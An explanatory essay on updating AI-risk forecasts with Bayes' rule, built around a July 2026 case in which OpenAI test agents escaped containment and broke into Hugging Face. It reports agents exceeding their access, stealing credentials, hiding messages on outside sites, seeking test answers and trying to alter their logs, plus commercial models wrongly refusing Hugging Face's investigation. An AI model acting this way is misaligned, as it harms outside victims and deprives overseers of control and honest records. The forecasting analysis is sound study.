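# How to update estimates of AI risk after a security incident: timing, severity and observed harm

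## Revising a probability after an incident, and the 2026 case used throughout

An estimate of AI risk is a number that a forecaster gives for some danger from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 or the year in which AI systems will acquire a dangerous ability. Forecasters cannot calculate these numbers from past disasters, because no such disasters have happened. They base them on arguments, trends and the opinions of specialists, then revise them after events such as a security incident at an AI laboratory. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision once the inputs are fixed. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs and deciding which estimate the incident is about.

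In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long chains of actions with software tools, without a person approving each step) escaped an isolated test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Commentators interpreted the incident differently. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that it was "clear evidence" that the world does not yet know how to build such systems safely. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* argued against playing the incident down, but granted that in one sense nothing about it was new, because AIs had cheated on benchmarks for years and had lately become very good at hacking, two "priced-in facts". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, pointed out that one unusual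 test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will behave this way.

All three claims can be right. Hobbhahn's is about whether anyone can contain these systems, the blog's is about what the systems can do and are inclined to do, and Dubach's is about frequency.

### The quantities people call "AI risk"

People argue most about the probability of catastrophe, which means little without a specific event and deadline. In September, an employee of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, gave both when he put the chance that AI kills "all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, CBS News reported. A break-in at one company is only indirect evidence about that probability. For a catastrophe to follow, more capable models would have to misbehave in a similar way, containment would have to fail again with more at stake, and companies and governments would have to keep failing to correct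 the problem.

A forecast of when AI will become dangerously capable is a probability distribution over years. In updating it, it helps to separate capability, what an AI system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do when it has the chance. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the break-in that it was publishing early partly to help people calibrate on what models could now do. Some of that information had already been published. The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, drew attention to a May paper on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on 157 of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. A forecaster who knew these results had less to learn about capability in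 July than one who did not. But ExploitGym does not measure propensity, so its scores did not show what agents would do if they found a way out of the test.

A third candidate is the arrival rate, the expected number of incidents of a given kind per unit of time. It depends on which kind of incident is counted. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but it also reported a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. These findings changed the estimated rate of platform break-ins differently from the estimated rate of unauthorised logins.

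Trust in a laboratory's safeguards concerns one organisation and can change quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff did not think it necessary to stop the run. A forecaster who reads that may trust OpenAI's safeguards much less but barely change their ten-year probability of catastrophe. Whether to trust other companies' safeguards less is a separate judgement. Anthropic and Meta both announced soon afterwards that their own models had got into outside networks during tests, which makes it harder to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

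### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

A prior is the probability a forecaster gave to a claim before the report of the incident arrived. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability for the claim divided by the probability against it, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 50% becomes even odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule connects them:

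new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Let H be the claim and E the evidence. Before the report arrives, the probability that H is true and E appears is P(H) × P(E given H). The probability that H is false and E appears is P(not H) × P(E given not H). Once E has appeared, only these two possibilities remain, so the new odds on H are the first probability divided by the second. The new probability of H is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

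Take the claim that a certain laboratory's containment is weak. Suppose that a public report of an escape has a 40% chance of appearing within the year if containment is weak, and a 10% chance if it is sound. (These inputs are invented, as are those in the other worked examples.) The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. Three forecasters with different priors read the report:

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a ratio of 4 | New probability | Change in percentage points |
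| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1/99 | 4/99 | 3.9% | +2.9 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 4/9 | 31% | +21 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 80% | +30 |

All three gave the report the same weight, although the sceptic at 1% moved by fewer percentage points than the waverer at 50%. The change in percentage points depends on the starting estimate as well as the weight given to the evidence, so it doesn't show on its own whether someone dismissed the report or overreacted to it. For the same reason, strong evidence can leave a low estimate low.

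Forecasters can also use the rule in reverse to check a revision that someone made by intuition. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 15% after an incident has moved from odds of 0.111 to odds of 0.176, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The forecaster can then ask whether the report is 1.6 times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false, and whether anything in the report justifies a higher or lower ratio.

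The two likelihoods are for a public report of an escape, which requires both that an escape happens and that the laboratory discloses it. The 40% above might come from a weak laboratory that has an escape with probability 0.80 and publishes half the time. The 10% might come from a sound laboratory that has an escape with probability 0.10 and always publishes. The likelihood ratio would then be 8 for the escape itself but only 4 for the public report. The more often sound laboratories disclose their escapes, the weaker a report is as evidence that a laboratory is weak.

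A ratio also applies to only one claim. Suppose the forecaster who gives weak containment at the leading laboratories a 50% probability thinks catastrophe has a 12% chance if containment is weak and an 8% chance if it is sound. The overall estimate is then 10%. If the report raises the probability of weak containment to 80%, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%, so a 30-point change in the belief about containment raises the estimate of catastrophe by 1.2 points. This calculation assumes that the report affects the estimate only through containment. A forecaster who also learned something about the propensity of agents would have to add that in, and might end up well above 11.2%.

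An incident is rarely described in a single document, so forecasters risk counting the same evidence twice. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied, but the ratio for a second document has to be calculated given the first. Suppose the first report has a ratio of 4 and a follow-up, given the first, has a ratio of 1.5. A forecaster who starts at 10% would move to 31% after the first report and 40% after the follow-up. Treating the follow-up as independent evidence with a ratio of 4 would wrongly give 64%.

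### Timing surprise, severity surprise and observed harm

Timing surprise is the gap between when a given kind of incident happened and when the forecaster expected it. If a forecaster expected the first break-in by unsupervised agents in mid-2028 and it happened in July 2026, the incident came early, with a timing surprise of two years.

Severity surprise is the difference between how serious an incident was and how serious the forecaster expected such an incident to be. The incident may be more or less serious than expected.

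Observed harm is the damage an incident actually did. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, so its observed harm is small by definition, even when the severity surprise is large.

"Timing surprise" and "severity surprise" are descriptive labels, not established terms in forecasting or risk analysis. Both depend on what a person expected, so two forecasters can read the same report and one can find the incident earlier or more severe than expected while the other finds it later or milder. Observed harm does not depend on expectations, although the estimate of it may change as investigators learn more.

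### The Hugging Face incident, by date of disclosure

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Outsiders learned the details gradually over four months, and several of those details changed which belief the evidence was relevant to.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account of the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end", gaining access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still working out whether customer data was affected. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. A forecaster reading this would reasonably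 have classified the incident as misuse, with an unknown person using AI to attack a target.

That reading lasted five days, until OpenAI announced on **21 July** that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cyber test inside the company, with their usual refusals turned down so that the test would show their full ability. They ran on a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI then called "pre-release". The company described the incident as unprecedented. The announcement did not change the evidence about capability, but forecasters who had raised their estimate that criminals were now doing this had to reverse that change and instead raise their estimate that agents may do this when nobody has asked them to. Writing the next day from the benchmark paper and the two companies' posts, Willison said the model broke in to steal the answers to its test, which was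 also OpenAI's account. The outside investigators later gave a somewhat different account of the aim.

**27 to 30 July.** Hugging Face published its longer reconstruction on 27 July. Fortune (2026) put it at 23 pages, against seven bullet points of new detail from OpenAI. According to Dubach's summary, the reconstruction recovered about 17,600 agent actions and added a detailed timeline. OpenAI now said in its bullet points that the "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. That matters to anyone who had inferred that a product that behaved this way was weeks from the market. Hugging Face also made corrections. It clarified that the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own infrastructure, and it softened its wording on whether the files the agents reached were answer keys. Dubach sees dated corrections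 like these as a sign that reporting is working, and would worry more about silent changes.

In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, about earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The date is an inference, since one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their work had begun a week before the talk, and they first went on site on 29 July. After the talk, the July incident could no longer be treated as isolated.

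Two reports came out on 26 August, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) linked to both. In its own technical report, OpenAI described the earlier events. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in shared company software on 12 May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. An outage on 4 July, after the alert of 27 June, led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the software. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The report also corrected an impression left by the July statement, which had said that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July,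 but OpenAI did not realise that it might be looking at its own agents until 20 July, when credentials in its files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The other report came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which gave the first outside account of the incident's scale (some 700 agents took part in the attack), the agents' goals, and their research into tampering with their own records. The investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes, the earlier training incidents or the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.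 OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two reports therefore overlap on about one week in July, and a forecaster had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account for the events of May and June and for how the company handled them.

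In early September, according to CBS News, researchers found that OpenAI agents had been using an obscure German wiki as another message board since May, with roughly 18,000 messages on it. On 17 September a Reuters story, which ran in Claims Journal as *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of that date, but the researchers thought the probing went further than the disclosure. Neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the July incident, and the researchers had no evidence that it led to a breach. Later in September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*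 explained that the company had first seen the July incident mainly as a security problem but now saw it as a misalignment problem, meaning that its models had resorted to strategies their developers did not intend. OpenAI still ranked the July break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that it had identified.

The time between an event and its disclosure varies considerably. The event dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the 13 May probing, whose date comes from Claims Journal. "At the latest" means that the Black Hat talk may already have disclosed the event.

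| Event | Date | When outsiders learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents leave a first message for one another in OpenAI's software | 12 May | 26 August at the latest |
| An agent uses an exposed Hugging Face user token to look for a file | 13 May | 26 August at the latest |
| Agents probe Hugging Face from two hijacked accounts | from 13 May | 17 September |
| Agents write a file to an outside platform (earliest that OpenAI has confirmed) | 26 May | 26 August at the latest |
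| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Agents compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | early August |

The break-in came to light within days because the victim had its own security team, while the quieter events took months to surface. Such delays directly affect timing surprise. Suppose a forecaster had predicted when agents would first act on an outside platform without permission. On 21 July, the available evidence would have led the forecaster to score that prediction against July. By 26 August, the correct date was 13 May, because OpenAI's report described an agent that had used someone else's exposed token on that date to search Hugging Face for a file. Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery in September did not change the date, but it was evidence about how serious the May activity had been.

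The newest disclosures concern the number of incidents. In October, *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, on the Romanian site Financiarul, repeated a figure from Fortune of more than 100 such incidents across the major laboratories, but a secondhand report is weak evidence. A more specific figure comes from the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta called the July attack the "predictable result" of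 OpenAI's internal culture. His claim concerns trust in one laboratory's safeguards, and if it is true, nobody who knew that culture should have been surprised by the attack.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint compares those 80 with 27 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by the time of the suit. No court has tested the allegations, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. But if that figure is correct, a forecaster who relied only on OpenAI's public disclosures underestimated the rate of loss-of-control incidents by a factor of about three. This category is much broader than break-ins at other companies.

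## Surprise and strength of evidence

A forecaster who had counted 27 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and then reads an allegation that there were more than 80 will probably be surprised. An event is surprising when the forecaster had given it a low probability, but how far a belief should move depends on the likelihood ratio. A surprising event can have a ratio of 1, in which case the belief should not change.

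When Hugging Face investigated the July incident, it asked leading commercial models for help, but they refused because their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, according to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose a forecaster would have given these events a 2% chance if containment at the leading laboratories is weak, and a 2% chance if it is sound. The events are surprising, but the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, so they should not change the forecaster's belief about containment.

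Now suppose the same forecaster thinks weak and sound containment are equally likely, and that the chance of a public report of an escape this year is 80% if containment is weak and 40% if it is sound. The overall probability of a report is 60%, so a report would not be surprising. But it is twice as likely if containment is weak, so seeing one doubles the odds of weak containment and raises the probability from 50% to 67%.

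Almost any incident becomes improbable once its description includes the date, the victim and the software flaw, but most of those details are about as improbable under one hypothesis as under the other.

Surprise does set a limit on how far a belief can rise. Bayes' rule can be written as

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

and since P(E given H) cannot exceed 1, the new probability of H is at most the old one divided by P(E). A forecaster who gave an incident a 60% chance cannot use it to raise any belief by a factor of more than 1.67. At 90% the limit is 1.11, and at 2% it is 50. So a large proportional increase requires a surprising event, but a surprising event need not produce any increase.

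### Alexander's argument about dramatic events

In his 2024 essay *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander asks whether it matters if COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. His argument that it matters very little goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the pandemic, people already knew that laboratories worked on dangerous viruses and that some had mediocre safety procedures.
2. A reasonable person should therefore already have given a pandemic caused by a lab leak a moderate chance, say 20% per decade.
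3. Whether a leak happened in one particular decade is partly luck, so it adds one data point to that estimate.
4. One data point raises the estimate to 27.5% if COVID was a leak, and leaves it at 19–20% if it was not.
5. Anyone who would ban risky virology at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 19–20% too.

The numbers in the fourth step come from a model with two theories. In the first, leaks are common and cause a pandemic in 33% of decades. In the second, they are rare and cause one in 10% of decades. Alexander starts with even odds between the theories, which gives an average chance of 21.5% per decade. A pandemic caused by a leak is 3.3 times as likely under the first theory, so after one occurs the odds are 3.3 to 1 in that theory's favor. A decade without one has a 67% chance under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, a ratio of 0.74.

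| | Before | After a leak | After a decade without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that leaks are common | 50% | 77% | 43% |
| Chance of a leak pandemic in the next decade | 21.5% | 27.7% | 19.8% |

(Alexander gets 27.5% because he rounds at an intermediate step.) The probability of each theory changes by 27 percentage points, but the forecast changes by only six, because the theories are just 23 points apart and 27% of 23 is about six. The revision is small because of the two theories he chose, which don't include one where leaks almost never happen.

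Suppose someone gave a 90% probability to the theory that leaks cause a pandemic in 0.1% of decades, and 10% to Alexander's theory that they are common. Their forecast would start at 3.4% and rise to 32% after a confirmed leak, higher than Alexander's own figure. He allows for this, since one of his exceptions is an event that someone thought so unlikely that a single case should overturn their view. But he adds that people who think leaks very unlikely should also demand strong evidence that COVID was one.

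He makes several other exceptions. The victims of a hurricane need help whether or not anyone's forecast changes. A dramatic event can remind people to add data they have neglected for years, or expose a flaw in their model, for example by showing that a known group has changed its methods. And some questions aren't about frequencies. For example, someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity has learned what the spouse is like and should revise a lot.

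This last exception fits the Hugging Face incident better than the lab-leak calculation does. The agents' behaviour is evidence of the propensity of their underlying models, and because the agents shared those models, the 700 attackers are not 700 independent observations.

Readers of the essay objected that most people had no model of lab leaks to begin with. Nobody can study every risk, and a person who had simply assumed that scientists were careful ought to learn a great deal from a disaster. The objection can be tested by asking how much experience stands behind the 20%. A forecaster can treat a prior as if it came from watching some number of earlier decades, a fifth of which had a leak pandemic, and then add the new decade to the count:

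| Decades of experience the prior is worth | After a leak | After a decade without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 18% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 19.8% |

All three forecasters said 20% beforehand. Alexander's model behaves roughly like the middle row, and the objectors describe the top row. They are right that someone with little evidence for their estimate should revise it a lot after a disaster. But that person should also revise it a lot when nothing happens, from 20% down to 10% after one quiet decade, and people who are shocked by disasters rarely revise that much after quiet periods.

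Almost everyone was near the top row in July 2026 when estimating how often unsupervised agents break into other companies, since OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented. Alexander's advice to barely change an estimate is therefore weaker for that rate than for terrorism or mass shootings, where he can point to many earlier cases. His advice works better for a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, if the forecaster had already thought through what such agents would do.

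Alexander accepts that dramatic events matter for another reason. He argues that Hollywood insiders knew about Harvey Weinstein, but the public allegations showed everyone who wanted to act that others would join them. A forecaster who learns little from an event can still expect it to change what governments and companies do.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Forecasters can also check their reaction to an incident before it happens. Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that a forecaster's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

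P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The two products are the probabilities that H is true with E and without it, so they have to add up to P(H).

The forecaster in the earlier example put the chance of weak containment at 50% and the chance of an escape report at 60%. A report raises the estimate of weak containment to 67%. A year without a report has a 20% chance if containment is weak and a 60% chance if it is sound, so it lowers the estimate to 25%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%, which is the original estimate. An estimate that would rise after an incident must therefore fall after a quiet year. Here the fall is larger than the rise because a quiet year was the less likely outcome.

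The rule constrains the average update, but an update in one direction can still be more likely than in the other. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should expect, with 99% probability, to become more confident. The likely rise of one percentage point is balanced by a 1% chance of falling to zero.

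Carlsmith wrote the essay because he had noticed people becoming much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected better models. He had made a similar mistake. In an earlier report he had estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI agents would exist by then. Because almost all the danger would come from such agents, these figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if the agents arrived. But when he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be far more frightened than that figure suggested. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

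The same check works for a security incident. Suppose that in June 2026 a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and thinks it 70% likely that agents will escape a test and attack another company within two years. The forecaster would probably raise the 5% to 12% on reading news of such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because the case where the incident happens contributes 0.7 × 12% = 8.4% to the average, which is already more than 5%.

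At least one of the numbers has to change. If 12% is the right estimate after an attack, and 2% the right estimate after two years without one, the forecaster should be at 9% now. If 5% is the right estimate now, the estimate after an attack can be at most 5% / 0.7 = 7.1%, and the other five points would be overreaction. Alternatively, the 70% chance of an attack may be too high. In Carlsmith's general version of this limit, the chance that a probability will later grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. Going from 5% to 12% is a factor of 2.4, so the forecaster can give that increase at most a 42% chance.

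The forecaster cannot work out which number to change from the arithmetic alone. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and Carlsmith agrees that this is no reason to raise the estimate before the flight. On AI he generally trusts his future self more, because he will have more data by then. It helps to list what news of an incident would contain that the forecaster does not already assume. If the list is empty, no new evidence supports the extra alarm, though the alarm may still show that the forecaster never took the original estimate seriously.

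Some increase in worry can be reasonable and predictable. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The person should expect to see no sign and then to put the risk of death at 10%. A forecaster who thinks dangerous AI is likely to arrive but probably survivable is in a similar position. They can expect to go from 8% to 10%, but a jump to 50% would need further evidence.

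These limits are most useful before an incident. After an incident, a forecaster who realises the old estimate was careless should replace it. Carlsmith warns against keeping a new estimate low merely to look consistent with an old one.

### Altman's reaction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". This baffled Alexander, who wrote in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Altman had read the literature on AI risk, so an event like this should have been a "bog-standard" expectation. Alexander found it hard to imagine the worldview of people who updated on the attack.

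But in the same post, replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander says it had been just barely plausible that AI would not go rogue and try to hack people, and that the incident ruled this out. Someone who had thought it quite plausible should therefore have raised their estimate of the risk a lot. Alexander's complaint is that Altman should not have thought so in the first place. Even this complaint may be unfair, because Altman also learned that his own company's agents could attack another business for days without OpenAI realising it. The general literature on AI risk contains no estimate of how good OpenAI's monitoring was in July 2026.

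### Stokes and Mowshowitz on a predictable failure

After METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in August, the technology writer Jon Stokes argued that nearly everything in it was predictable, because developers had trained the models to raise a score and the models had done so. He allowed one possible exception, the agents' attempt to alter their logs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, agreed that much of it was predictable but did not see why that made it better news. He had always worried that AI systems would keep failing in predictable ways, with worse results each time, until one failure was catastrophic.

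Evidence from before the incident supports Mowshowitz's prediction, so it was not just hindsight. His July post *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* lists months of earlier sandbox escapes and warnings that such an incident was likely, some of them in OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two forecasters can both have expected an incident, giving it a 90% chance, and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one thinks the incident shows a tendency that developers will fail to correct, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%. The other thinks developers will fix the tendency long before the stakes are high, and puts the probability at 1%. When the incident happens, the limit given earlier means that the first can go no higher than 33% and the second no higher than 1.1%. Having expected the incident is a good reason for both to stay roughly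 where they were. It is no reason to think that 1% was the better starting estimate, because the forecasters disagree about the probability of catastrophe, not the probability of the incident.

Stokes's argument is therefore not reassuring by itself. Anyone who says the attack should worry nobody because it was predictable is assuming that the earlier risk estimate was low. An estimate that already accounted for agents attacking outsiders to raise a test score may have been quite high.

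Mowshowitz goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that anyone who expected all this has conceded the argument. Someone can consistently expect agents to break rules in pursuit of an assigned goal and also expect companies to catch the problem in tests. Mowshowitz replies that almost everything people use agents for involves an assigned goal. This is a strong reason to think the behaviour could recur often, but a weaker guide to whether anyone will be able to stop it, and the probability of catastrophe depends on both.

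According to Mowshowitz, the investigators found no instruction telling the agents to succeed at any cost. Some readers had suspected there was one, which would have made the attack an extreme case of obedience. An attack without that instruction is very improbable if agents attack outsiders only when told to stop at nothing, but not if they do it under ordinary pressure to score well. The finding therefore bears on the dispute, and it can shift a forecaster's view of propensity even if the forecaster expected the attack.

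Stokes also argued that METR was always going to find something like this, because this is what METR believes in and looks for. He has a point about the report's tone. If investigators would write an alarmed report whether or not the agents were dangerous, their alarm has a likelihood ratio near 1, so forecasters should discount it. But the investigators' outlook cannot explain why hundreds of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another joined the same attack, and forecasters have to explain that fact whoever reports it.

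By October, Higgins (2026) had made a more sceptical version of the argument in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He wrote that the agents had not really been "cheating" or "hacking"; OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, and they had followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames the panic on journalists and researchers who repeated the industry's story about how powerful its agents are. His wording is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding that the agents broke into another company's systems. Even on his account, the same path would be just as logical for other badly restricted agents. If he is right, the incident is weaker evidence that agents have extraordinary abilities, but still strong evidence about containment.

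Mowshowitz applied his own reasoning again in November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He said he made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones, and he told readers who were making major updates that this was probably wise but meant they had been mistaken before. A major update doesn't generally imply an earlier mistake. If a forecaster has good reason to give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they will have to make a large revision even though their forecast was sound. His case against these readers is stronger, because he argues that people inside the companies had been saying the same thing publicly for some time.

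Whether someone expected an incident also depends on which of its features are counted. Mowshowitz had predicted this kind of incident, but he wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the investigators' findings matched the predictions on more levels at once than he had been considering. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also underestimated the scale. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says she initially assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that one agent had launched several helpers, or that the test had involved several agents by design. She then learned that about 1,200 separate agents had found a way to communicate and had formed large teams.

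A forecaster who expected a break-in can still learn a lot from it. Suppose the forecaster had given a 20% probability to the claim that agents readily organise themselves without instructions. Suppose also that, given a break-in, cooperation on this scale has a 30% chance if the claim is true and a 3% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, so seeing such cooperation raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 71%, even if the forecaster had been certain that a break-in was coming.

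## Timing: an incident that comes earlier or later than expected

A forecaster can be certain that a break-in will happen and still be wrong about when. To measure that error, the forecaster needs a waiting-time distribution, which gives the probability that the first incident of a specified kind will have happened by each future date. The forecaster can use the median as the expected date and measure how much earlier or later the incident came.

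The spread of a forecast matters as much as its median. Suppose two people both had a median of mid-2028 for the first break-in by unsupervised agents, but one gave a 1% chance of a break-in by July 2026 and the other gave 20%. The incident came two years early for both, yet only the person who said 1% has much reason to think their model of the world was wrong.

### The arrival-rate model

The simplest model of waiting times assumes that incidents happen at random with a constant arrival rate, λ. Given λ, the chance of t years without an incident is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ for break-ins by AI agents, so a forecaster needs a prior over the possible rates. Statisticians often choose a gamma distribution because it keeps the arithmetic easy. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ) and a mean of *a*/*b*. It roughly describes the beliefs of someone who has already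 seen *a* incidents in *b* years.

Suppose the first incident comes after t years. The update then has three steps:

1. If the rate is λ, the probability density of a first incident at time t is λ × e^(−λt).
2. Multiplying this by the prior gives λ^a × e^(−(b+t)λ).
3. That is the shape of Gamma(a + 1, b + t), so the new mean rate is (a + 1) / (b + t).

If the incident rate is λ, the probability that t years pass without an incident is e^(−λt). After t such years, the new mean rate is a / (b + t). Whether or not an incident occurs, the forecaster adds the number of incidents to a and the number of years to b.

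Suppose a forecaster began counting incidents on 11 January 2026 with a prior of Gamma(1, 2 years), which has a mean of 0.5 incidents a year. Averaged over possible rates, the chance of no incident in the first t years is 2 / (2 + t). The median wait is therefore two years, and the chance of an incident within six months is 20%. The Hugging Face break-in began six months later, on 11 July, which raises the mean rate to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 a year. The table compares this forecaster with one whose prior has the same mean but is much narrower, Gamma(10, 20 years).

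| What happens | Mean rate per year, prior Gamma(1, 2) | Mean rate per year, prior Gamma(10, 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing observed yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First incident at 6 months | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| First incident at 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First incident at 4 years | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 6 months without an incident | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The two forecasters gave similar chances of an incident in the first six months (20% and 22%), so it surprised them about equally. But it raises one forecaster's estimate by 60% and the other's by 7%, because the latter's prior is firmer, equivalent to ten times as much experience.

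An incident can also come later than the median and still raise the estimated rate. The firmer forecaster's median wait is 17 months, but a first incident at 20 months would still raise the estimate slightly, because one incident in 20 months is a higher rate than 0.5 a year. In this model, a first incident raises the estimate if it comes before b/a years, which is two years for both forecasters, and lowers it if it comes later.

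The effect of an early date also fades. If no second incident happens by January 2028, the forecaster with the open prior will have seen one incident in two years and will be back at 0.5, as if the incident had come on the last day. Under a constant rate, the estimate depends only on the number of incidents and the length of the period.

### Growing capability and growing use

The model assumes that the rate stays constant, that one incident does not affect the chance of another, and that the forecaster hears about every incident. A change in reporting can look like a change in the rate. The rate is not constant for AI agents, because they become more capable every few months and companies run more of them.

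Counting exposure instead of calendar time fixes part of the problem. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could happen, such as the number of agents multiplied by the time they run. Suppose the number of agents tripled at the start of the six months. The forecaster has then observed 1.5 years of activity at the old level, and the July incident raises the mean rate only to 2 / 3.5 = 0.57 per year of activity at that level. With three times as many agents running, that is 1.7 incidents per calendar year. The forecaster has learned little about how dangerous each agent is but should still expect many more incidents.

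Even six months without an incident would have given an estimate of 1 / 3.5 = 0.29 incidents per year of old-level activity, or 0.86 per calendar year, which is above the original 0.5.

If each new model is better at breaking out than the last, an hour of work by an agent in July carries more risk than an hour in January. Adjusting for exposure does not account for this, so the forecaster also has to let the rate of incidents per hour of work change over time.

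The July events also violated the assumption that incidents are independent. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that, according to OpenAI's report, the agents that compromised the company's own infrastructure on 19 July had found the earlier agents' message board and built on their work. Treating the two intrusions as independent events occurring at a constant rate would overstate how much evidence they provide about that rate, but they do show that one incident can make the next more likely.

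### How Fukushima changed the estimated risk of a meltdown

Nuclear power has the same statistical problem but a longer record. Shortly after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, a French engineer and an economist claimed in a newspaper that the risk of a nuclear accident over the next 30 years was near 50% in France and more than 100% in Europe. They had counted four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They multiplied that rate by the number of reactors and by 30 years.

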